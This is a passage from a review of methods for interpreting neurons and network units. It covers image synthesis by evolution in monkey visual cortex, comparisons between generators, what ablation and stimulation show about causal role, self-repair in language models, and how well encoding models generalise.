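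Their tests also showed that one run may not reach the highest peak. In the deeper layers, searches that started from the 20 best photographs reached somewhat higher activations than those that started from random codes. Ten random starts led to activations usually within 10% of one another, but to visibly different images. In the two deepest layers examined, a code halfway between two of these solutions activated the unit less than either solution did. The unit may have several separate peaks, or it may have one ridge that curves away from the straight line between two solutions. In either case, a single evolved image is only one example of what drives the unit strongly.

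### Results in monkeys

Ponce and colleagues ran 46 searches at sites in the inferior temporal cortex of six monkeys. In 45 of the searches, firing in response to the synthetic images rose significantly. Each animal's average rise was between 25 and 84 spikes per second, while responses to the reference images changed by between −11 and +9.

The comparison with natural images was less one-sided. The strongest response to an evolved image was significantly higher than the strongest response to a reference image in 24 of the 46 searches. One search showed the reverse, and the other 21 showed no clear difference. The reference images also came from small collections, one of 108 pictures and another of 2,550, so a larger collection might have contained stronger natural stimuli. The one site that responded more strongly to a natural image responded best to pictures of an animal-care worker in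 a protective mask and gown, whom the monkey saw every day. The evolved image for this site somewhat resembled that person but evoked about four fewer spikes per second.

The searches often ended in images that were hard to name. One PIT neuron repeatedly produced a brown object topped by a smaller pink or brown area with dark spots. Two days after one of these searches, the researchers tested the neuron on the full set of 2,550 natural images, and five of the ten that evoked the strongest responses showed the head and torso of a monkey. The evolved image was consistent with this preference without being a picture of a monkey, and it evoked a stronger response than the photographs did.

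The researchers could check the method against established knowledge in V1, where experimenters can measure the orientation a neuron prefers by showing it striped patterns. In six searches at four V1 sites in a seventh monkey, they measured which orientations dominated the part of the evolved image inside the receptive field, and compared this profile with the site's responses to stripes of different orientations. The correlation averaged 0.59, against 0.01 for shuffled data, and was significant in five of the six searches. The method therefore recovered a property that the researchers had measured independently, though in only one animal.

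The strongest test of the evolved images as explanations was whether they could predict responses to photographs not used in the search. The researchers described each image by its activations in a late layer of AlexNet, a network almost identical to CaffeNet. After a search, they ranked 60,000 or 100,300 photographs by how closely their activations correlated with those of the evolved image. They then recorded the same neuron's responses to the ten nearest photographs, ten from the middle of the ranking and the ten farthest. In three monkeys, median firing fell by 5.7 to 21.1 spikes per second with each step from the nearest group to the middle to the farthest.

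This is a held-out prediction, but a coarse one, because it sorts photographs into three groups and does not predict individual responses. Nearby neurons often share preferences, so photographs of monkeys might excite many sites in an array whose neurons prefer monkeys. A stricter test would also show each neuron the photographs nearest to another neuron's evolved image, similar to how Walker and Sinz showed each mouse neuron the MEIs made for 149 others.

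### The generator remains

A search without an encoding model still depends on assumptions, because it can reach only the images that the generator can produce. Some of the images that Ponce and colleagues evolved contained a patch of the same shape just right of center. The patch appeared in a variety of searches, including simulated ones with no animal. The researchers easily recognized it as a flaw in the generator, but a subtler bias could go unnoticed.

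The search can work without a generator when a model supplies gradients. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* starts from random noise and optimizes images, without restricting them to natural-looking ones, to find what would most excite individual voxels, the small volumes of brain tissue that fMRI measures. Recordings from a neuron supply no gradient, so the search depends much more on a good generator. When Xiao and Kreiman let the genetic algorithm vary an image's pixels directly, it did poorly in most layers of an artificial network, although it worked as well as the generators in one early layer.

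Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, measured how much the choice of generator matters by using two at once. The first was DeePSim, the generator in XDREAM, which tends to produce textures and fragments without whole objects. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* explains that parts of DeePSim's code space not covered in its training can produce images unlike any object. The second was BigGAN, which generates realistic, centered objects from a code of 256 numbers. Half of the numbers control the object's category, and the other half control properties such as its pose and size. When Wang and Ponce used both generators to reconstruct random photographs, DeePSim came much closer. BigGAN tended to produce an object whatever the photograph showed.

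In each session the researchers chose one site in V1, V4 or PIT and ran a separate search with each generator. They mixed the two sets of images in random order, so a change in the recording or in the monkey's attention would affect both searches. Both searches used an algorithm that keeps a cloud of candidate codes and shifts and reshapes it toward the highest-scoring codes. A search counted as successful if firing in two consecutive generations was significantly higher than in the first two. The analysis covers 154 sessions in two monkeys.

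| Area | Sessions | Successful texture searches | Successful object searches | Response after the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | Higher to textures |
| V4 | 38 | 37 | 20 | Higher to textures |
| PIT | 106 | 67 | 65 | No significant difference |

An experimenter using only BigGAN could have concluded that the V1 sites had no preference a search could find. The initial responses would also have been misleading. BigGAN's first images evoked stronger responses than DeePSim's in all three areas, but DeePSim's texture search soon overtook BigGAN's object search in V1 and V4.

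The definition of success is lenient, because a search can run for up to 60 generations and needs only two good ones in a row. Even so, the V1 object searches never met it, and other measures of success showed the same trends. The texture searches in PIT succeeded far less often than the searches in the 2019 experiment, where 45 of 46 succeeded, but the earlier searches could last four times as long and Ponce's team judged them by a different statistical test.

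PIT's average responses to the two kinds of image were similar, but their timing differed. Wang and Ponce scored images by average firing from 50 to 200 milliseconds after they appeared. In 10-millisecond steps, evolved textures produced more firing up to about 90 milliseconds, and evolved objects produced more from 110 milliseconds onward. V4 did not show this reversal. A shorter counting window would therefore have made the PIT sites appear to prefer textures or objects, depending on when it fell.

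### Artificial units preferred textures

Wang and Ponce ran the same paired searches on units in artificial vision networks. In every layer, DeePSim's images reached higher activations than BigGAN's, whether the search used an evolutionary algorithm or gradient ascent. The gap was smallest in the last layer, whose units stand for object categories. PIT neurons showed no such gap on average. The researchers conclude that current networks don't capture the flexibility of the primate visual system.

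This is a concrete reason to suspect that encoding models have blind spots, since a model that takes its features from such a network may overrate textures and underrate objects. The cause is unclear, because the two generators differ in architecture, training and code size, and Wang and Ponce did not test these differences separately. They argue that DeePSim was not simply easier to steer, because it would then have outperformed the other generator in every brain area, and it did not. But texture searches became slower and less successful from V1 to PIT, so some PIT searches may have ended before they reached the best textures DeePSim could produce.

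### Agreement between generators as a test

At one PIT site, the texture search ended with a brown curved surface and the object search with a bird-like creature on grass. The site fired about equally to both images. A researcher using only BigGAN might have explained the site as a bird detector, but the brown surface contradicts this because it contains no bird. The images appear to share a curved edge, which forms the bird's neck in one and stands almost alone in the other. At another site, both images had an orange-red spot in the same place.

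Wang and Ponce checked whether such resemblances held in general. They first estimated which part of the image mattered in each search by testing how well the visual features at each location predicted the site's responses. The resulting maps from the two generators had a median correlation of 0.13 when they came from the same site and 0.004 when from different sites. This suggests that the two searches often relied on the same part of the image, but the maps don't show that this part looked the same in both.

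They then used an artificial network to measure how similar the final images looked. Pairs from the same site had an average similarity of 0.414, compared with 0.397 for pairs from different sites. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.009) but much smaller than the spread of about 0.08 within each group. If both sets of scores follow normal distributions, a pair from the same site would be more alike than a random pair from different sites only about 56% of the time, where 50% is chance. The p-value is also uncertain because the test treats the 23,562 pairs from different sites as independent, although they all come from the same 154 sessions.

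We might expect a low figure even if shared parts are the right explanation, because the measure covers the whole image and the shared part may be small. The 154 pairs also include searches that failed. Wang and Ponce also made cleaner versions of the images by fitting a model to each search and optimizing a new image on that model. These were more alike overall, but the advantage of same-site pairs hardly changed (0.539 against 0.521).

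Many of the recordings also mixed spikes from several neurons. If one neuron at a site responded to a texture and its neighbor to an object, the two searches could find effective images that have nothing in common. Wang and Ponce favor the explanation that the images share local features, but they don't rule out that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. Experimenters could test for shared features directly by showing the supposed shared part alone, then removing it from both images to see whether the response falls.

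Using several generators is useful even when their images disagree. Each search gives a lower limit on how strongly the neuron can respond:

max of r over images from one generator ≤ max of r over all images

A second generator may produce an image that evokes a stronger response, which would refute the claim that the first search had found the best stimulus. If both generators reach the same response level with different images, any explanation that fits only one of the images is wrong or incomplete. Wang and Ponce therefore recommend using several generators, to reduce the risk of mistaking a generator's biases, or human expectations about objects, for properties of the neuron.

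The same check applies to units in artificial networks, because feature visualization also depends on an image prior. An explanation based on one generator's images should at least predict how the unit responds to another generator's images. A successful prediction is still limited evidence, because two generators trained on similar photographs may share a bias.

### Tuning looks different near a peak

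A tuning curve shows how a neuron's response changes as one property of the stimulus varies. Some studies of face-selective neurons reported ramps, where firing keeps rising as a facial feature becomes more extreme. Wang and Ponce (2022), in *Tuning landscapes of the ventral stream*, found smooth bell-shaped curves around the images that searches produced. They proposed that every classic tuning curve is a slice through a many-dimensional landscape, so its shape depends on where the experimenter cuts.

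One neuron could produce both shapes. Suppose its firing rate is 100 exp(−x²/2) spikes per second, where x is the distance from its preferred stimulus along one dimension. Testing x = −1, 0 and 1 gives 61, 100 and 61 spikes per second, which is a bell. Testing x = 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 gives 88, 32 and 4, which is a ramp, because all three stimuli lie on the same side of the peak.

The 2026 experiments tested this idea in BigGAN's code space, with two more monkeys in addition to the original pair. After an object search, the researchers took the average final code z* and changed it in small steps along one direction v at a time:

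r(α) = f(G(z* + αv))

Here G is the generator, f is the neuron's response and α is the step size. The experimenters adjusted the steps so that the images changed by similar amounts in every direction, and repeated the measurement for 10 to 20 orthogonal directions.

Among curves with a significant change in response, 52% were bell-shaped and 12% were ramps when the search had raised firing strongly, compared with 25% and 36% when it had not. The peaks also lay closer to the starting image after the successful searches. The landscape account predicts both results. But the comparison is across searches, and neurons that are easy to drive may differ from the rest in other ways. Measuring the same neuron at several distances from one peak would separate the two explanations.

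Distance from a peak may also affect how tolerant a neuron appears to be of changes in an image's size, position or rotation. In two monkeys, Ponce and colleagues found that such changes disturbed the order of a neuron's responses more for three evolved images than for three natural ones. They concluded that measured tolerance may depend on how effective the stimuli are. But their choice of images could also explain the result. The evolved images all came from the last generation and so probably drew similar responses, which noise can easily reorder, while the natural ones included both the nearest and the farthest matches to the evolved image.

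## The case that prediction and control leave a unit's role open

Even if searches with several generators agreed on what drives a neuron, and new photographs confirmed it, we still wouldn't know what the animal does with the neuron's firing. He et al. write that the activity profiles of individual neurons are often not enough to explain how a system computes. Encoding models, MEIs and evolved images all describe how images affect a neuron's firing, but the neuron's role depends on how that firing affects behavior.

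### Present, used, and used for what

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish information that a system represents from information that it uses in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. A system represents something if an observer can decode it from the system's activity, and uses it if later processing depends on it. They cite a study of human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorized the object. Language models likewise encode linguistic properties that their training task doesn't require. Decoding accuracy for a property does not necessarily reflect how much the model's behavior depends on that property.

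Hu and colleagues also distinguish causal relevance from causal role. A unit is causally relevant to a behavior if changing the unit changes the behavior. Its causal role is the operation it performs, and several operations may be consistent with the same change in behavior. They advise researchers to identify the role by stating the supposed operation in advance and using it to predict where and when an intervention should have an effect, which later quantities should change, and which should stay the same.

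### Why an image is a weak intervention on one neuron

An experimenter who shows an image intervenes only on the eyes. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015) concludes that, when models are interpreted one at a time, only encoding models from experiments with controlled stimuli support unambiguous causal statements. These statements are about whether the stimulus affects the response, not how neurons affect one another. *Causal and anti-causal learning in pattern recognition for neuroimaging* (2015) gives an example with two brain signals, in which an encoding model shows that the stimulus affects one signal but cannot show how the two are causally related.

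The difficulty is that an image changes many neurons at once. Let u be the activity of the target neuron, v the activity of all the other neurons that influence a behavior y by routes that bypass u. A small change to the image then changes the behavior by about

Δy ≈ (∂y/∂u) · Δu + (∂y/∂v) · Δv

The first term is the neuron's own contribution, but the experimenter observes only the sum. A direct intervention changes u while the image stays the same. Ideally Δv is then zero, so any change in behavior must have come through u. Neuroscientists can intervene by passing a small current through an electrode, silencing cells with a drug, or using optogenetics to control selected neurons with light. In an artificial network, researchers can overwrite the unit's value, which is called ablation when it removes the unit's normal contribution.

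Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo tried to drive one V4 site while keeping others quiet, which comes closer to a direct intervention than most experiments with images. But they could limit activity only at the sites they recorded. Neurons in earlier areas also had to respond differently, or the new image could not have affected V4.

### Three circuits that no image can tell apart

An invented example shows how much this leaves open. Let s be the amount of curved edge in an image, and let two units, u and v, both respond with exactly s. The output y could depend on them in three ways:

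- relay: y = u
- spectator: y = v
- gate: y = v if u is above 0, and otherwise y = 0

For every possible image, u and the output y are the same in all three circuits. An encoding model could therefore predict u perfectly in all three. The MEI would also be the same, and showing it would raise y by the same amount. The circuits' outputs differ only when someone changes u directly, as the values of y for an image with s = 10 show.

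| Experiment | Relay | Spectator | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the image | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Show the image and silence u | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Show the image and raise u to 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

Silencing u shows that it is causally relevant in the relay and the gate but not in the spectator circuit. It doesn't show which role u plays, because the relay and the gate give the same result. In the relay, u determines the size of the output, a role that *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* calls instructive. In the gate, u is permissive, meaning that it only allows v to determine the output's size. Raising u distinguishes the two roles, because only the relay's output changes with it.

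Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, would require a researcher to specify three things before making a claim about such a unit. One is the estimand, the exact quantity that would answer the question. For the claim that the output depends on u, it could be the average drop in output when the experimenter silences u:

average over images x of [ y(x) − y(x; do(u := 0)) ]

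The notation do(u := 0) means setting u to zero and letting the rest of the network run. The researcher must also specify the class of interventions, which might include only silencing u or also setting it to other values. The equivalence class is the set of explanations that fit the evidence equally well. With images alone, it contains all three circuits. If u's circuit is the relay, silencing u reduces the set to the relay and the gate, and raising u leaves only the relay.

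Joshi and colleagues sort claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder. The lowest rung concerns associations, the next the effects of interventions, and the highest what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. For example, if a description correctly predicts when a feature activates on new text, that is evidence of an association and does not confirm the feature's causal role. Ablating a group of components can show that their removal changes behavior on the tested prompts, but not that the group is the only mechanism for that behavior.

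Their highest rung includes claims that a component was necessary for a particular output, because these claims require a decision about what else to hold fixed. In an artificial network, a researcher can easily rerun the same input with the unit silenced, but must still decide whether to hold the other units' activity fixed or let it change in response.

### Songbirds and the limits of silencing

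In a brain, other neurons do react to a direct intervention, which can make its results misleading. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) used a drug to silence Nif in five zebra finches. Nif is a small brain area that excites HVC, which is thought to generate the timing of the song. The birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but so badly that they sounded like babbling juveniles. The same dose injected 300 to 500 micrometers above Nif, closer to HVC, left the song intact, so leakage into HVC does not explain the effect.

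They also destroyed Nif permanently in five birds. When these birds began singing again two days later, their songs were similar to those from before the operation. The birds had not practiced in the meantime, so they could not have relearned the song.

Recordings from HVC explained the conflict. After the researchers destroyed Nif on one side, spontaneous activity in HVC fell sharply, then recovered over several hours. The song returned to its earlier form by the second day. The main analysis covers only the four of 11 birds that lost more than 80% of Nif, but greater damage to Nif was associated with larger changes in HVC. Most likely, HVC can produce the song without Nif but needs time to adjust to the sudden loss of its input. Silencing Nif had shown that it was causally relevant, and an experimenter could easily have concluded from this that Nif stored part of the song.

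The same conflict appeared in rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Silencing their motor cortex severely disrupted the movement, but rats with permanent damage to the area performed it normally when tested five to ten days later. One rat underwent both procedures and showed both results.

However, recovery after permanent damage doesn't prove that an area had no role, because another area may have taken over. *Methods matter* gives the example of the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, which can each trigger eye movements. Permanent damage to either one causes only a temporary deficit, but damage to both causes a lasting one. Hu and colleagues give a similar example from mice preparing a movement. When researchers briefly silenced the relevant cortical area in one hemisphere, its activity pattern quickly recovered, but when they silenced it in both,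 the pattern did not recover before the end of the delay. Disabling areas together can therefore reveal a role that disabling only one would miss.

### Compensation in language models

Language models can compensate for the loss of a component within a single run. To predict the next token, which is a word or word fragment, a model gives each candidate a score called a logit. Some of its attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, directly raise the correct candidate's logit. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated one head at a time by replacing its output with its output on unrelated text. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit, but the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, other parts of the model have made up about 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this self-repair and found it in models of several families and sizes, but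 it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction.

When part of a mechanism is removed, other parts can compensate and hide most of its contribution. Given a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the small language model GPT-2 assigns a higher logit to "Mary" than to "John", and three attention heads are mainly responsible for writing "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that removing all three changes the difference between the two logits by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight known backup heads make up for most of the loss. Removing the backups as well causes 1.9 times as much damage as the summed effects of removing each head alone.

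A change to the invented circuit shows how this can happen. Let u still respond with s, but let v respond with s − u, and let the output be y = u + v. Normally v is silent for every image and the output is s. If someone silences u, v rises from 0 to s and the output stays the same. Silencing v alone doesn't change the output either. Someone who tested one unit at a time would therefore dismiss both, although silencing them together reduces the output to zero.

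Gong and colleagues prove that further measurements on the intact network may not distinguish a silent backup from an irrelevant unit. The two can match in their activity, in the effect of ablating each alone, and in how sensitive the output is to small changes in them. Gong and colleagues instead measure how much a head's ablation effect grows once the main heads are removed. In the GPT-2 example, this measure ranked a randomly chosen backup above another randomly chosen head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best measure on the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads, causing similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so damage alone did not reveal the backups. The method requires researchers to know the main heads first.

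Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such backups do not switch on when something fails. In the invented circuit, v computes s − u all the time, and silencing u merely makes this visible. To look for the same pattern in language models, they had four models judge statements as true or false and varied the activity of one or two key neurons in steps. At a dose of λ = 1 the neuron keeps its normal activity, at −1 it takes the value it has for the matching statement of opposite truth, and at 0 it lies halfway between. The contribution of a later unit r to the correct verdict followed a line:

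E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

A negative slope γ_r means that the unit counteracts the key neurons, supporting the verdict more as they weaken. Support from a backup that switched on would instead stay flat until the signal dropped to some level, then rise. Of 81 later units that the key neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the response at intermediate doses, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. Other smooth curves might fit as well, but the result counts against a sudden switch. A single ablation could not have shown this because it measures only one point on the line.

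### Selectivity as a guide to importance

Direct interventions would matter less if responses usually revealed roles, but the evidence is mixed in both fields. *Playing the electric light orchestra*, a review of stimulation in visual cortex, describes many cases where a site's preferences predicted the effect of stimulating it. In the motion area MST, for instance, stimulation shifted judgments of direction according to the direction the site preferred. But *Perceptual "Read-Out" of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT* reports that, although all the stimulated sites were strongly selective for direction, their contribution to a direction task also depended on their tuning to binocular disparity, a depth cue irrelevant to the task.

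*A latent pool of neurons silenced by sensory-evoked inhibition* describes an experiment that stimulated groups of neurons in the touch area of mouse cortex. It reports that the number of activated neurons carrying no stimulus, movement or reward signal predicted how far stimulation biased the animals' choices, while the tuning of the stimulated group had no significant effect. But the stimulated groups consisted mostly of these unresponsive neurons and had weak overall selectivity, so the experiment had little chance of detecting an effect of tuning.

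Hu and colleagues cite a 2018 study of artificial networks by Ari Morcos and three colleagues, which found that selective units are sometimes no more important to a task than others. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) gives a more extreme case. It identifies neurons selective for the agent of a sentence, the one who acts. Removing them from a medium-sized model raised its score at identifying agents by 14.4%. Removing neurons selective for time expressions lowered the corresponding score by 2.4% to 4.9%. Each figure comes from one training run, and the model was trained further after the removal, so it may have compensated for the loss, as an animal can after a lesion.

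The gap also appears with features learned by sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activity as a combination of a few features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes features that detect patterns in the input from features that influence the words the model produces. One feature responded strongly to the word "primary", but amplifying it did not steer the text meaningfully. Strong amplification only made the model repeat "school", as if completing "primary school".

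Manipulating some units does clearly change behavior, and Hu and colleagues cite 2020 work by David Bau and others that found such units among those with a recognizable meaning. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, one neuron in a Llama model and a pair in each of the other three models accounted for 53% to 57% of the models' effect on the true-or-false verdict. The researchers first noticed these neurons for their selectivity, since their activity separated true from false statements especially sharply. But they still needed the intervention, because other units whose output weights favored words for truth or falsity had no effect or opposed the correct verdict.

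*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similarly clear effect in six models. Ablating neurons important for one language task impaired other language tasks by 20.4% and tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. But the researchers had selected the neurons by their estimated effect on the output, not by what made them respond. The result shows that some neurons have specialized effects, but not whether the neurons' responses would have revealed those effects.

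Sometimes a single unit's effect is too small to measure. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) scored the importance of neurons for reasoning on two halves of a dataset and compared the rankings. For single neurons, the rank correlation was 0.059, so the rankings barely agreed. For groups of about 100 neurons, the correlation was 0.781. The true-or-false experiments probably gave clearer results because they used a narrow task and selected neurons with unusually large effects.

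### A model that chooses where to stimulate

Experimenters can try to connect responses and roles by using a model to predict the effect of a direct intervention. Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025) did this in *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, with two macaques that had electrodes in posterior IT. Their networks arranged artificial units on a simulated sheet of cortex, where neighboring units tended to respond alike. They recorded the monkeys' responses to 4,000 generated images, then placed a simulated grid of 64 electrodes where it best matched the real one, which paired each electrode with a location in the model.

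For each candidate electrode, the researchers generated sequences of seven images that changed gradually along the direction to which the site was tuned. They then simulated a current that raised activity most at the electrode and less with distance, with activity capped at a maximum rate. They picked the combinations of electrode and image sequence for which the model predicted the largest change in choices.

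In the monkey's version of the task, one of the seven images appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the animal then chose which of the sequence's two end images it resembled more. On half of the trials, the researchers passed a 50-microampere current through the selected electrode for 200 milliseconds. For trials with and without current, they plotted how often the monkey chose one end image against the shown image's position in the sequence. The behavioral shift was the difference between the areas under the two curves.

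| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | Both monkeys | Monkey 1 only |
| Correlation of predicted and actual shifts | 0.58 and 0.53 | 0.09 |
| Overall shift in the intended direction | Not significant | Significant (p = 0.043) |

In the first experiment, sites with larger predicted effects tended to have larger actual effects. The correlation across both monkeys was 0.53 (about 28% of the variance), and the model tended to overestimate the shifts. But stimulation did not reliably move choices in the intended direction. The second experiment allowed electrodes to be closer together, which provided more candidate sites. Choices shifted as intended, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation of the shifts, but the model no longer predicted which sites would have larger effects. This experiment could not be repeated in the other monkey because its recording signal had deteriorated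 too far.

No single experiment therefore showed both accurate predictions and a reliable shift. Mehrer and colleagues also did not test randomly chosen sites and images for comparison, so the shift in the second experiment is evidence that stimulating IT affects choices but only weak evidence that the model's selection helped. Because the current affects many neurons around the electrode, even a stronger result would be about the role of a small patch of cortex rather than one neuron.

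A related problem is that a shift in choices does not reveal what the animal saw. In *Perceptography unveils the causal contribution of inferior temporal cortex to visual perception*, Shahbazi, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained monkeys to report when light pulses stimulated their inferior temporal (IT) cortex. They combined this stimulation with machine-generated images to characterize how it changed what the monkeys saw.

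### The reply from the other views

Supporters of prediction and control can accept all these findings and still say their claims don't depend on them. The claim "u responds to curved edges" is true in every version of the invented circuit, whatever happens when u is silenced. Likewise, Walker and Sinz reported which images excite V1 neurons. They would have needed evidence of use only if they had claimed that the mouse relies on those neurons to recognize corners or checkerboards.

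Joshi and colleagues' proposed standard supports this reply. If a claim is about a unit's response, measurements of that response are the right evidence. In their example, activity that predicts when a language model will refuse a request justifies the claim that refusal can be decoded from that activity. Such evidence is also enough for some practical uses. A unit that reliably responds to a dangerous topic could serve as a warning signal even if the model never uses it. But someone who wants to change the model's behavior by editing the unit needs to know what depends on it.

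Neel Nanda and others have proposed measuring progress by success on well-chosen practical tasks instead of by internal measures. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on such a task carries over to the real goal only if the task rules out internal explanations that would work for the task but fail for the goal.

Supporters of encoding models can also treat a unit's role as one more thing to predict. Feather and colleagues already require a complete brain model to match behavior, and the microstimulation study added simulated currents to such a model. Tests of a unit's role would have to include interventions inside the animal or network, because the relay, the spectator and the gate all produce the same output when tested with images alone.

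The reply applies only to claims that stay within the evidence, and researchers' wording often suggests more. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method supported. They call these potential gaps, because verbs such as "encodes" may just be conventional in the field. But a reader who learns that a unit "detects faces" may reasonably assume that the network uses it to detect faces, which nobody can know from the unit's responses alone.

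## How far the results extend to other images, subjects and brain areas

A claim that a neuron responds to curved edges covers far more images than researchers can test. They usually support such a claim with a held-out score. How strongly the score supports the claim depends on how much the test stimuli differ from those used to fit the model. The table lists five kinds of test, roughly from easiest to hardest, although a model can fail an earlier test and pass a later one.

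| Test stimuli or subjects | What differs from the fitting data | Fault the test can expose |
|---|---|---|
| New images of the same kind | Only the individual images | The model has memorized its training images |
| Images the model synthesized | The model predicts extreme responses | The model overrates some images |
| Images from another model or search | The images lie where the model's own search did not go | The model underrates some images |
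| New kinds of stimulus | The type of image, such as moving dots instead of photographs | The model relies on regularities of its training material |
| New subjects | The brain | The model has fitted the peculiarities of one individual |

A short calculation shows why a good result on the first test says little about the others. Let P(x) be how often image x occurs in the material used for fitting and for the first test, Q(x) how often it occurs in some new set, and e(x) the model's squared error on it. Then

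average error on the new set = Σ P(x) · [Q(x)/P(x)] · e(x) ≤ k · (average error on the old set)

where k is the largest value of Q(x)/P(x). If the new set contains the same images in different proportions, and none is more than three times as common as before, the average error can at most triple. But a synthesized pattern that never occurs among photographs has P(x) = 0. There is then no finite k, and the score on photographs puts no limit on the error.

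Even a modest change in the images can make a model's predictions much less accurate. *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models* (2024) examines models of macaque visual cortex that predict responses well when the images are split at random into training and test sets. When the two sets differ systematically, accuracy can fall to as little as 20% of that level. A simple measure of the difference between the sets predicts how well the models will do, so researchers can partly foresee such a failure before recording any responses.

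Results on the second and third tests are mixed. Images synthesized with Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo's V4 models drove most sites, but the models predicted responses to these images less accurately than responses to photographs. The simple models that Ponce and colleagues fitted in PIT underestimated responses to evolved images.

### New kinds of stimulus in the mouse

*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* combines the fourth test with a version of the fifth. The researchers trained a shared core on more than 900 minutes of responses to natural video, from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. They then froze the core and, for each of four new mice, fitted only the animal-specific readouts and two small animal-specific modules that handle eye position and behavior. This fitting used between 4 and 76 minutes of video per mouse.

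The models were tested on new videos and on five kinds of stimulus absent from the training data: still photographs, drifting striped patches, flashing dots, moving noise patterns and fields of moving dots. Accuracy was the correlation divided by each neuron's noise ceiling. For new videos, the models with the shared core exceeded 0.65 for the median neuron in every mouse after less than 30 minutes of training data, whereas models trained from scratch on a single mouse needed more than 60 minutes. For the striped patches, the models with the shared core exceeded 0.55 after 16 minutes, and the others took over an hour.

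The square of each score is roughly the share of explainable variance that the model captures, so 0.65 corresponds to 42% and 0.55 to 30%. Some of what the model learned therefore generalizes to unfamiliar stimuli, but much of the typical neuron's response to them remains unexplained.

The success with new mice shows that features learned from eight mice are a good basis for describing neurons in others, but not that a description of one mouse's neuron would hold for any particular neuron in another. A neuron in one mouse has no exact counterpart in another, so no model can predict its responses without some data from that neuron.

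The researchers also checked whether the model could replace a classical experiment. In three mice, they measured the preferred orientations of about 30,000 neurons and compared them with those of the neurons' digital copies. The median difference was 4 degrees among the 11% of neurons with the strongest tuning in the model, and 7 degrees in a broader group of 43%. They conclude that experimenters can save time with the animal by measuring such tuning in a validated model. This seems reasonable for properties close to those they tested. But nobody had optimized the gratings, dots or noise patterns to find the model's errors, so passing this test doesn't replace the closed-loop test with MEIs.

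Another check used each neuron's readout weights instead of its responses. These weights contain information about the neuron's anatomy. A simple classifier given only the weights identified which of 11 cell types a neuron belonged to with 32% accuracy, compared with 9% by chance. If the model had merely memorized responses to videos, there would be no obvious reason for its weights to predict cell type.

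The internal differences that Lima and Beyeler found between models with similar scores also affect what a classifier can decode from them. The researchers trained eight versions of a mouse V1 model on recordings from three mice that ran freely in an arena. They then froze the models, showed them striped patterns and trained a simple classifier to identify which of eight orientations each pattern had from the models' internal activity. Two models had almost equal scores for predicting neurons (0.527 and 0.533), but the classifier was right 77.6% of the time with one and 61.4% with the other. When the task was to detect a faint target, results for the same two models were almost equal.

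The prediction score still correlated with performance across the eight versions, at 0.79 on the orientation task and 0.88 on the detection task. The classifiers used only the models' activity, so their results can't show which of the two models is closer to the mouse. They do suggest that striped patterns might separate the two models where natural video doesn't, provided that the internal difference also affects the predicted responses.

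### Images made for other people's brains

Human experiments allow a stricter test with new subjects. Many brain regions, unlike single neurons, have counterparts in other people, so researchers can make an image from one group's data and show it to another group without refitting anything.

Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) did this with fMRI in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*. They passed film clips through Inception V3, a network trained to classify objects, and reduced its activity to about 78,000 features per frame. They then used linear regression to relate these features to each voxel's response. They made images by gradient ascent from random noise for five regions: V3, the object-selective region LO, the fusiform face area (FFA), the extrastriate body area (EBA) and the retrosplenial complex (RSC), which responds to scenes.

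The researchers first showed two people images made for whole regions. In each person, four of the five regions responded more to the images made for them than to those made for other regions. The difference was significant in FFA, EBA and RSC for one person, and only in FFA for the other. Next, the researchers made images from the average predictions for four people and showed these images to four others. V3, EBA and FFA responded significantly more to the images made for them. RSC also responded more to its images, but not significantly, and the researchers report no such effect for LO.

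As in the mouse experiment, the comparison with images made for other targets helps rule out general excitation, but it doesn't show whether an ordinary photograph would have worked as well. The images for FFA also contained recognizable parts of faces, so the old rule "show it a face" might have passed the same test. The scans tested only images made for whole regions. Shinkle and Lescroart judged the images for single voxels by eye. Some of these suggested an unknown body-selective patch, which they say needs to be confirmed by experiment.

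Other studies rely more on models for their checks. Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroVolve*, synthesized images for visual regions and for the amygdala, a deep brain structure involved in emotion. Jang and Kragel (2025), in *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks*, made images for the amygdala and its parts. All of this work started from human recordings, but only some of the synthesized images were tested on human brains.

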